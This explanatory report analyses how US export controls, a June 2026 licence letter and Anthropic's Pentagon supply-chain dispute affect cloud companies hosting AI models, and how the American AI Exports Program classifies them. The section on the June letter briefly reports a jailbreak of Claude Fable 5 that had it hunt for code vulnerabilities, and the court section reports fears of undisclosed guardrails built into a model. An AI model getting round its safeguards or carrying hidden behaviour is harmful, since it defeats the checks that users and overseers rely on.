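Large cloud companies are the most exposed to this part of the rule because they advertise the links between their data centres as an advantage. An AWS region normally consists of several groups of data centres with fast connections between them, so a customer's software keeps running if one building fails. Such a region sounds much like a unified whole. Two regions on different continents are harder to classify, since customers can copy data between them but often treat them as separate. Morrison Foerster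 suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese-headquartered customers separate from the rest.

### Chips that are already in place

Most of the chips a customer might rent next month are already in a data centre, but BIS can still require a licence for them because the EAR can treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. If Microsoft sends 1,000 H100s to Frankfurt for European customers and later rents all of them to a Chinese company, the shipment needs no licence under section 744.24, but the change of use does. The change would need one even if Microsoft had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

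This logic doesn't work for a data centre that was already serving Chinese customers above the threshold before 19 November, because its use hasn't changed. BIS gave these operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those who continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS may be less sure of its power over chips that are already in place, and is using the operators' need for the next generation of chips as leverage. Certain shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

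If several companies share a data centre, it may be hard to tell which of them should apply for a licence. BIS says that the owner or operator of the data centre, "or other party making the transfer", must get the licence when the use changes. AWS is clearly the applicant if it owns both the building and the chips. But if a financing company owns the chips, a local firm runs the building and a lab decides which customers to serve, each could say that another should apply. The Diffusion Rule put this duty on one company, the owner of the equipment.

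When Amazon starts selling Trainium3 chips outside AWS next year, it will have to ask buyers about their customers. At present it rents out the chips itself and can check its own customers. A foreign buyer, however, might install 2,000 of the chips and rent 600 of them to a Chinese company. If Amazon knew of that plan when it shipped the chips, it would need a licence.

### Selling answers instead of chips

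Section 744.24 clearly covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS). It is less clear whether the section also covers model hosting, where the customer receives a model's outputs but doesn't control the chips.

The wording favours a broad reading. BIS refers to "direct or indirect" access and to computing power provided "to or for" a company. When a hosted model writes a report for a Chinese bank, the operator is providing computing power for the bank. BIS also says it wants to prevent the use of chips for "training or running" advanced models. BIS used the narrower term IaaS in its January rule and could have repeated it if it meant only the rental of raw computing.

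But a company that buys answers can't use the chips to train its own model, and training is the danger BIS emphasises in its summary of the rule. BIS's older opinions on remotely used software support the same view, and Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows those opinions considerably but doesn't entirely overturn them. The exemption for recommender systems doesn't settle the question, because a Chinese retailer could run a recommender system on chips it rents directly.

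Even on the broad reading, few customers would reach the threshold. A law firm that sends Claude a thousand leases a day shares chips with many other users and uses only a tiny part of their capacity. A company whose requests fully occupied 758 H100s would be one of the larger buyers of AI anywhere. But if BIS counted every chip that might handle a customer's request, even the law firm could exceed the threshold, because the cloud service may spread requests over thousands of chips. BIS is very unlikely to have meant that, though without a method for counting shared chips, a company can't tell whether it is over the threshold.

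If hosting counts, the cloud company's position will depend on how it sells the model. On Bedrock, AWS has both the chips and the knowledge that could trigger a licence requirement. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, but AWS could still identify a Chinese-owned buyer from its account and billing records. If a lab rents servers from AWS and sells answers through its own website, AWS may not know who the buyers are. The buyers would still have indirect access to AWS's chips, but AWS might lack the knowledge the section requires.

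The question rarely arises for some models, such as Claude, which Anthropic has refused to sell to companies majority-owned by entities in China since September 2025. Openly available models in a cloud company's catalogue often have no such restriction, so hosting them carries more risk under this rule than hosting Claude.

### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a worse status under the export controls for governments that tolerate evasion.

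The exclusion for American-headquartered companies applies only if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. This gives American cloud companies an advantage. If AWS and a Malaysian operator each want 1,000 H100s for neighbouring sites in Johor, the Malaysian operator's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait, while AWS's supplier has to file a monthly report.

The exclusion applies only to these five countries. The November rule restored the older licence requirement for Country Group D:4, which includes the United Arab Emirates, so an American cloud company still needs a licence or a licence exception to put chips in Abu Dhabi.

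It also does not affect section 744.24. The table applies both tests to a data centre that receives 1,000 H100s and rents them all to one customer.

| Data centre | Operator's headquarters | Customer's headquarters | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | United States | United States | No, but the exporter must file reports | No |
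| Singapore | United States | China | No, but the exporter must file reports | Yes |
| Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Yes | No |
| Germany | Germany | China | No | Yes |
| Germany | United States | Germany, with users in Shanghai | No | No |
| Virginia | United States | China | No | Apparently not, because nobody exports the chips |

The exclusion is harder to apply when a cloud company leases capacity from a smaller operator, as many do. Suppose a Malaysian firm buys 1,000 H100s and rents all of them to Microsoft for five years. BIS's summary excludes chips "destined to" American companies, and these chips are going to a Malaysian one. But Morrison Foerster describe the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", and Microsoft might count as the end user. If it does, a local operator can get chips without a licence when it rents them to a big American company,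 but needs a licence when it serves local businesses.

### Objections to the November rule

Supporters say the rule was overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such gaps for years. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese-headquartered companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves.

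The harder dispute is over the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote users, about which Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions. Wiley thinks the export controls did not bar such remote access before November, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 support this. BIS can reasonably change its policy for future rentals, but an operator that relied on the two published opinions would have a strong complaint if BIS penalised it for rentals before the change.

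How the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may explain some of the rule's drafting problems, such as the switch between "an entity" and "companies", though BIS's own rules have had gaps too. Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson reports that Commerce used its powers under the 2018 Act to do this.

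Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on the method for adding up linked data centres. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Operators with large Chinese customers need their licences by 17 February, so they will probably have to apply before BIS has responded to any comments.

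## When the government restricts a lab whose models a cloud sells

BIS's rules on chips and data centres apply to equipment that a cloud company ships or operates. The government can also restrict a model or the lab that made it, and a cloud company that hosts the model may then have to act on a decision addressed to someone else. American officials have put the weights of advanced models on the export control list, ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two Claude models, and declared Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain.

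### Model weights as a controlled export

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091, an export control classification for the weights of AI models. It covered closed models, whose developers haven't published the weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that anyone who held the weights could more easily remove a lab's safeguards, and that one stolen copy could spread anywhere. The rule didn't cover published weights, or closed models weaker than the best published one, since a hostile buyer could download something as good.

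BIS didn't restrict remote use, so a customer in Brazil could send questions to a model in Virginia without anyone needing a licence. But if a cloud company copied the model's weights to a data centre in São Paulo to give that customer faster answers, it was exporting them. For places outside the United States and 18 favoured allies and partners, officials would review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

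A licence exception made this much easier for companies headquartered in the favoured places. AWS could have put Claude in São Paulo without a licence if the site met certain security conditions. A Brazilian cloud company that wanted to host Claude there would have needed a licence and probably wouldn't have got one.

Some of those security conditions were awkward for a company that hosts several labs' models. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, required the host to store weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. Amazon's Bedrock has a separate account for each lab, but those accounts can share hardware, so Amazon might have needed separate storage devices for Claude and GPT.

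Another condition concerned theft of the weights through the model's own connections. If an interface could send out enough data to leak the weights within six months, the host could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. Bedrock already works through an API. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up a terabyte, which can be sent in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second. A popular model sends its users more text than that, so most large hosting services would have had to meet this condition.

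BIS also warned cloud companies through Red Flag 28. In the EAR, a red flag is a circumstance that should prompt a company to ask questions before it goes ahead. This one applied when a company provided IaaS or other computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favoured places. BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would export the weights without a licence, and that the cloud company would have "aided and abetted" the violation. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, it had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to get one.

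Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the warning was meant for American cloud companies training models in the United States for the American subsidiaries of foreign firms. If an Indian company's subsidiary in Texas had trained a model on AWS servers in Virginia, no chip would have left the country, but AWS would have had to ask whether the weights would be sent to India.

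BIS never enforced these controls, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 rule deleted ECCN 4E091. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS also deleted Red Flag 28 and a provision covering weights trained abroad on controlled chips. Both depended on 4E091 and would have had no purpose without it.

Section 744.24 apparently doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. With the old control deleted, that company could apparently take home the weights of any model it trained there, unless another control covered the company or its use of the model. The old control would have mattered only for a big project. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations per second, 20,000 of them would need nearly five months to reach 10^26 operations.

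### The letter of 12 June 2026

Claude Fable 5 reached AWS customers on 9 June 2026 through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, according to AI Radar's summary of an AWS notice. A limited group of approved customers could also use Mythos 5, a version without Fable's safety classifiers. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models.

Anthropic had to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

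Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because the government informs one company that it needs a licence rather than writing a rule for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

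Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, but Anthropic said he gave no details of the concern behind it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. This essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said a demonstration had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also argued that no lab could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

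The report of the jailbreak seems to have come from Amazon, which both hosts Claude and competes with Anthropic. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the order reportedly followed a report that Amazon had shared with the administration. Amazon's position made it well placed to notice a flaw and gave it mixed motives for reporting one. But Amazon stood to lose sales of Fable on Bedrock, and telling officials about a jailbreak isn't the same as asking them to block the model.

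### What the cloud companies had to do

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't separate out foreign nationals at short notice. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic runs the models on Claude Platform on AWS, so it could stop them there itself. On Bedrock, AWS runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic can't enter, so AWS must have carried out that shutdown.

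The letter was addressed to Anthropic, and section 744.22(b) imposes a licence requirement on the person BIS informs. AWS might therefore have argued that it needed no licence to keep serving its own copy of Fable. That argument would have been risky because AWS knew about the order, and the government could have accused it of helping Anthropic break the order or sent it a letter of its own.

A cloud company would also have struggled to carry out the narrower ban that Lutnick had ordered. AWS knows which company owns an account and which permissions each user has, but it doesn't normally know every user's citizenship. If an American hospital subscribed to Fable and a Canadian nurse used it in Chicago, AWS couldn't tell from the hospital's address that the nurse was Canadian. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and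 their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

Mayer Brown point out that the letter, read broadly, could also require licences when foreign employees maintain AI infrastructure, even inside the United States. AWS might then have needed to know the nationality of the engineers who ran Fable as well as the customers who used it.

The letter went much further than ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations at the time.

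| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Weights of advanced closed models | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Company that needed a licence | Any exporter of the weights | Anthropic |
| Use through an API | Not controlled | Controlled for foreign nationals |
| Foreign staff of American companies | Exempt | Covered |
| Favoured allies | Eligible for a licence exception | Covered like other countries |
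| Outcome | Never enforced, deleted in November 2026 | Enforced at once, withdrawn within weeks |

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown thinks Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export. The letter contradicted BIS's advisory opinions on remote use, which were still on the agency's website. The pending Remote Access Security Act would also be unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

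The letter has two other legal weaknesses. The EAR control technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use another item, but Lutnick didn't name any item for which Claude was required. The provision on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian in Chicago and an officer in Beijing.

Mayer Brown accepts that BIS had a factual basis for its concern, because the models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The firm also suggests that BIS may have been trying to control only dangerous outputs, not AI models in general. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

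Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the controls, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that Anthropic's cooperation had "yielded significant progress". The decision didn't cover Fable 5, which stayed restricted for a time even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

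By mid-July the controls on both models had ended. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". He attributed the change to BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", and didn't concede that the order had been unlawful. Commerce could do the same to another lab, and the cloud companies hosting that lab's models would again have little time to react. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical limits in a temporary export category, which would be more predictable because every developer would know which models worried the government.

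### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The government had already been in conflict with Anthropic for months over military use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special Claude Gov models through other companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail what followed.

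Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" as a condition of putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

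Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was dangerous, even though the second implied that the Pentagon needed it.

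Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Formal letters dated 3 March followed. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first of its kind for an American company.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still do

Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors. Read literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon from renting Trainium chips to Anthropic, Google from supplying it with TPUs, and all three from selling Claude, even to civilian customers such as lawyers. Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited any legal authority in the social media posts announcing these measures, according to *Anthropic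 Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026).

A California judge blocked the broader measures on 26 March, and the cloud companies kept doing business with Anthropic, including a new investment by Amazon in April. The formal designations rest on purchasing laws, which cover what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. The Pentagon can use them to keep Claude out of its own systems, but they are a poor basis for regulating Amazon's sales to private customers such as law firms.

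The table compares the literal ban with the position after the court rulings of August and September.

| Cloud company's activity | Hegseth's ban, read literally | After the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Selling Claude to a private customer | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Investing in Anthropic or renting it chips | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Selling Claude to a civilian agency | Prohibited, and Trump had told agencies to stop using it | Apparently allowed, though an agency may choose another supplier |
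| Supplying Claude for Pentagon work | Prohibited | Still restricted under the surviving designation |

The last row may be hard to apply to a company that uses Claude internally. If Amazon's engineers use Claude to write code for a shopping website, the Pentagon isn't buying anything. But if they use it to write software for a Pentagon contract, the Pentagon may regard Claude as part of what it is buying. Amazon would then need to know which tools its engineers used on each project.

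### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, it challenged the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence purchasing law. The other designation was made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company notified of an exclusion under the relevant statute can take its case to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

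Anthropic won in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalties. She also found that the § 3252 designation was arbitrary and violated the statute's terms, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Anthropic lost its argument about the separation of powers.

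The way Claude was delivered to the Pentagon mattered a good deal in the California case. The government first argued that Anthropic could reach into Claude through a back door after deployment, but backed away from that claim. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't read them. By the end, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

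The government's better argument was about what a lab does before it delivers a model. Lawfare describes the government's concern that Anthropic might build in undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's own moral views, which could endanger soldiers and civilians. Cloud hosting offers little protection against that, because AWS can block Anthropic's access to a deployed copy without knowing what Anthropic trained it to do. This limitation applies to any lab's model. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and was discussing work on Mythos, which officials would be unlikely to do if they suspected the company of sabotage.

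Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's judgement at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June. After the California ruling, it told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, so Anthropic's win against one didn't undermine the other (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)).

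The appeals court upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). Every lab influences the models it trains, so that reasoning could also apply to OpenAI or Google if the government came to distrust them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

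### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

The dispute had left the Pentagon short of models for classified work, because Anthropic had been the only model developer with classified status. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI. SpaceX had recently merged with xAI, which makes the Grok models. The agreements allow "any lawful use", the term Anthropic had refused.

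Curry (2026) reports in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* that the Pentagon will get models from Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and infrastructure from AWS and Microsoft Azure. It might also get early versions of models from Reflection AI, which had not yet released any.

AWS and Microsoft therefore seem to have joined as infrastructure suppliers, although both also train models. This is less certain than Curry's account suggests, because SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that it was unclear which products the contracts covered. The distinction between infrastructure suppliers and model suppliers is also less meaningful for a company that hosts models. If the Pentagon rents Azure and runs GPT on it, Microsoft supplies the computers and OpenAI trained the model,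 but either company might be selling the model to the Pentagon.

Curry lists Google, by contrast, as a supplier of models, even though it also has a large cloud business. A company's label in these agreements seems to depend on what the Pentagon wanted from it, so the label could change in the next contract.

The Pentagon took on AWS while excluding Anthropic, but AWS continued to offer Claude in GovCloud, its separate cloud for American government agencies and their contractors. AWS lists these model families there:

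- Amazon's Nova
- Anthropic's Claude
- Meta's Llama
- Nvidia's Nemotron
- OpenAI's GPT and open-weight models
- xAI's Grok

The AWS list is undated, but it includes GPT models that OpenAI kept off Bedrock until late April 2026, so AWS was almost certainly still offering Claude in GovCloud after the designation. This doesn't mean the Pentagon was free to buy it, because GovCloud also serves civilian agencies and private contractors, and AWS tells customers to check which compliance levels each model has reached.

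A model's presence in GovCloud is also not evidence that it runs on the classified networks covered by the May agreements. GovCloud meets the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information. The May agreements are for Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified systems, and AWS has separate Secret and Top Secret clouds for that work.

Microsoft has offered OpenAI's models in its government cloud since 2024. Because Microsoft and AWS each sell several labs' models, they lose less when the government decides against one lab. AWS tells agencies that a choice of models lets them keep working when one becomes "temporarily unavailable". An agency that loses Claude can switch to GPT or Grok through Bedrock and remain an AWS customer, but Anthropic loses the sale.

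## The American AI Exports Program and its consortia

One part of the Commerce Department decides where American chips may go, and another, the International Trade Administration, helps companies sell them abroad. Its main tool for AI is the American AI Exports Program, now the American SI Exports Program. The program classifies companies by what they supply to a package of AI products, so a cloud company can be classified differently for each thing it sells.

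President Trump ordered the programme on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme, and the department announced the launch on 21 October, the last day allowed (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*).

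The detailed rules came in April 2026, when the International Trade Administration called for proposals from "pre-set" consortia. These are standing teams of companies that can offer a complete set of AI products, even without a buyer yet. American officials would present the teams' packages to foreign governments and companies for them to choose from.

### Five layers, with cloud services beside chips

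A full-stack package must include something from each of five layers. The nationality rules differ by layer, and several refer to a "country of concern", a category from the 2026 defence authorisation act that includes China.

| Layer | Contents | Rule on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and related infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | At least 51% US content by value creates a presumption in the package's favour |
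| 2. Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | Members can't be based in a country of concern or majority-owned from one |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner must be at least 51% American-owned and American-controlled |
| 4. Security | Protection for models and systems | Same as Layer 2 |
| 5. Applications | Software for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming | Same as Layer 2 |

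Cloud services share Layer 1 with chips, so AWS and Nvidia compete to be the main supplier of the same layer even though one rents out computing and the other sells parts. *AI Consortia*, a page on the Department of Commerce's website, lists data centres, cooling systems, chips, servers, storage and networking under Layer 1, but not cloud services. The omission probably has no effect, because the April notice is the formal text and Commerce promised in it to interpret the layers "expansively".

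Some cloud products are hard to put in one layer. When a hospital abroad pays AWS for a request to Claude on Bedrock, the price covers the use of a chip and a model, along with some security checks. Commerce has not published a method for dividing that price between Layers 1, 3 and 4. The division matters because the membership rules depend on how much each company supplies within a layer.

A company may supply several layers, and a consortium has no minimum number of members. Amazon has its own chips, cloud service and models, and it sells security tools and business software. Read literally, the rules might allow Amazon to offer a full-stack package alone, although Commerce describes consortia as teams of companies.

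A company may also join several consortia, with a different role in each. OpenAI could supply models to a package led by AWS and to a competing one led by Microsoft, and lead a third itself. This suits hybrid relationships because a lab that already sells through three clouds doesn't have to choose one for its exports, and a cloud company can work with rival labs in different packages.

### Who must join and who may lead

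For each layer, Commerce requires only the company that supplies the largest share by value to join the consortium. Applicants value goods at their ex-factory price and services at their contract value.

Applicants normally have to identify subcontractors only when this is needed to calculate the hardware's US content. But the notice also asks them to describe the two largest suppliers outside the consortium in Layers 1, 2 and 5. That request doesn't cover Layer 3, so a lab outside the consortium may get less attention in the application than a chip supplier outside it.

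One company, the anchor member, leads the consortium, submits the proposal and deals with Commerce. It must meet these conditions:

- It has experience of selling abroad and can manage delivery in several countries.
- It is an American company with its main place of business in the United States.
- It has no foreign ultimate parent.
- No country of concern, or company or citizen of one, holds a majority of its shares or votes.

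The third condition excludes, for example, the American subsidiary of a Korean electronics company, even if the subsidiary makes its products in Texas. All three large cloud companies qualify easily. The anchor doesn't have to be the largest supplier, so a small software firm could lead a package in which Amazon provides most of the value.

The condition on experience contains a drafting slip. An anchor must be able to manage delivery "for that layer", but the sentence hasn't mentioned a layer. Commerce probably means the layer the anchor supplies. On that reading, a consulting firm couldn't lead a consortium it had organised if it supplied nothing to the package.

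According to its *FAQs*, the Department of Commerce expects members to have agreements to take part and encourages anchors to describe them, but it doesn't require written confirmation from each member. A lab's name in a proposal is therefore weaker evidence of its commitment than a supply contract would be.

### An invented package

The companies in this example are real, but the package and its figures are invented. Suppose a consortium offers a package to hospitals in Chile. Layer 1 costs $100 million. AWS supplies $55 million of it, with 60% US content, and Nvidia supplies the other $45 million, with 40% US content. In Layer 3, OpenAI supplies $12 million worth of models and Anthropic supplies $8 million worth.

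The US content of Layer 1 is an average weighted by value:

**(55 × 0.60 + 45 × 0.40) ÷ 100 = (33 + 18) ÷ 100 = 51%**

The package just reaches the threshold. If AWS's US content were 59% instead of 60%, the total would be 50.45%, and the package would lose the presumption.

AWS must be a member because it is the largest supplier in Layer 1, as must OpenAI, the largest in Layer 3. Nvidia and Anthropic may join but don't have to. The test compares companies only within a layer, so Nvidia's membership is optional even though its chips cost nearly four times as much as OpenAI's models.

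If the two labs' figures were reversed, Anthropic would have to join and OpenAI could stay out. Neither Amazon's investments in both labs nor Anthropic's work on Trainium affects this. A buyer's preference for one model over another could decide which lab is a required member.

| Version of the invented package | Required member for Layer 1 | Required member for Layer 3 | US content of Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
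| As described | AWS | OpenAI | 51% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic swap values | AWS | Anthropic | 51% |
| AWS and Nvidia swap values | Nvidia | OpenAI | 49% |
| AWS counts as the provider of both models | AWS | AWS | 51% |

The last row depends on the meaning of "providing", which Commerce doesn't define. The company providing the most in a layer must join, but it isn't obvious who provides a hosted model. If the hospitals buy GPT and Claude through Bedrock, AWS could reasonably say it provides all $20 million of Layer 3, since it runs both models. Neither lab would then have to join.

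The argument is weaker for Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic would have a good claim to be the provider, although the hospitals would still pay through AWS. Two packages with the same model at the same price could therefore have different required members.

A lab outside the consortium is still subject to the programme's rules, because the ownership test for models applies to whoever owns the model's intellectual property. Even if Anthropic were only a supplier, the anchor would need enough information about Anthropic's owners to show that Claude qualifies.

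### Counting a cloud service as hardware

Commerce defines US content as the share of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, American assembly and American services "associated with the manufacturing". This works fairly well for a server assembled in Texas from imported chips and American metalwork, but badly for a cloud contract, because the customer is also paying for electricity, buildings, software and engineers, and nobody manufactures anything for that customer.

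The notice equates "the hardware portion of the proposal" with Layer 1, although Layer 1 includes cloud services. Those services could be handled in at least three ways. To compare the results, suppose that AWS's $55 million consists of $25 million for equipment, including $8 million of US content, and $30 million for running the service, including $25 million for American staff and software. The US content then totals $33 million, as in the example.

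| Treatment of the service part | Calculation, in millions of dollars | US content |
|---|---|---|
| Count it like any other product, with all its American value | (33 + 18) ÷ 100 | 51% |
| Leave it out of the calculation | (8 + 18) ÷ 70 | 37% |
| Include its price in the total, but count only manufacturing as US content | (8 + 18) ÷ 100 | 26% |

The text gives some support to each reading. Layer 1 expressly includes cloud services, which supports including them. But the word "hardware" supports leaving them out, and the definition of US content supports the lowest figure. Commerce would have little reason to prefer the lowest figure, since it would penalise American cloud companies for selling American services. A cloud company will want its services included.

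A similar question arises for chips such as Trainium3, because much of the value of an advanced chip lies in its design. A Taiwanese-made chip might have substantial US content if Commerce counts design as a service associated with manufacturing, but would have far less if it counts only work linked to an American factory.

Renting can also change which company is the largest supplier. In the example, Nvidia sells chips directly to the consortium's customer. AWS could instead buy those chips, install them in its own data centre and rent them out, making all of Layer 1 an AWS service. Nvidia would then be a supplier to AWS and could not be the required member. A contract for several years of cloud services may also cost more than the machines, which would further increase the cloud company's share.

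Commerce says it won't automatically disqualify a package below the 51% threshold or accept one above it. An applicant has to make only "reasonable efforts" to show that its package meets the threshold, and if Commerce later learns that the true figure is lower, it may ask for adjustments. But another passage makes the hardware test compulsory unless a foreign company qualifies for a special exception, which is hard to reconcile with treating the threshold as only a presumption.

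The rules on Chinese suppliers are also unclear. Applicants must disclose any Layer 1 product from a company in a country of concern, which implies that some such products are acceptable. But a consortium can't have members, subcontractors or local partners from those countries. Applicants could probably buy a Chinese-made cooling pump if they disclosed it, but not hire a Chinese company to install the cooling system.

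### Who owns the model

Commerce assesses a model by the company that owns its intellectual property. American people or entities must own and control at least 51% of that company, and no country of concern, or company or citizen of such a country, may own or control it. Neither condition depends on where the model runs or who sells it, so moving Claude from Bedrock to Google Cloud wouldn't affect its status.

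The first condition is stricter than the equivalent one for the other layers. For data, security and applications, Commerce excludes companies in which a country of concern has a *majority* interest, but the rule for models omits the word "majority". Read literally, the rule for models could exclude a publicly traded lab because a Chinese citizen owned a few of its shares, which would be absurd. Commerce presumably means a stake large enough to bring influence.

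A cloud company's investment can help a lab meet the second condition. Amazon's and Google's projected stakes in Anthropic add up to 28.4%, more than half of the American ownership it needs. But those shares carry almost no voting rights, so they help Anthropic meet the "owned" part of the test much more than the "controlled" part. Anthropic would have to show American control mainly through its other shareholders. A listed company often sees only the names of the banks and brokers that hold its shares for investors, which makes an exact percentage of American ownership difficult to prove.

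Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can qualify more easily. If the owner isn't 51% American, an American company can satisfy that condition by deploying, adapting, securing and supporting the model. AWS or Microsoft could therefore act as the American deployer of an open model from the French lab Mistral and include it in a package. A closed Mistral model would need a special exception. Commerce won't accept an open model developed by a company from a country of concern, so a cloud company that hosts Chinese models in its ordinary catalogue has to leave them out of its export package.

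This is one of the few places where Commerce gives model hosting its own legal effect. A cloud company can make up for the model owner's nationality by deploying the model, but only if the model is open.

### Two meanings of "national champion"

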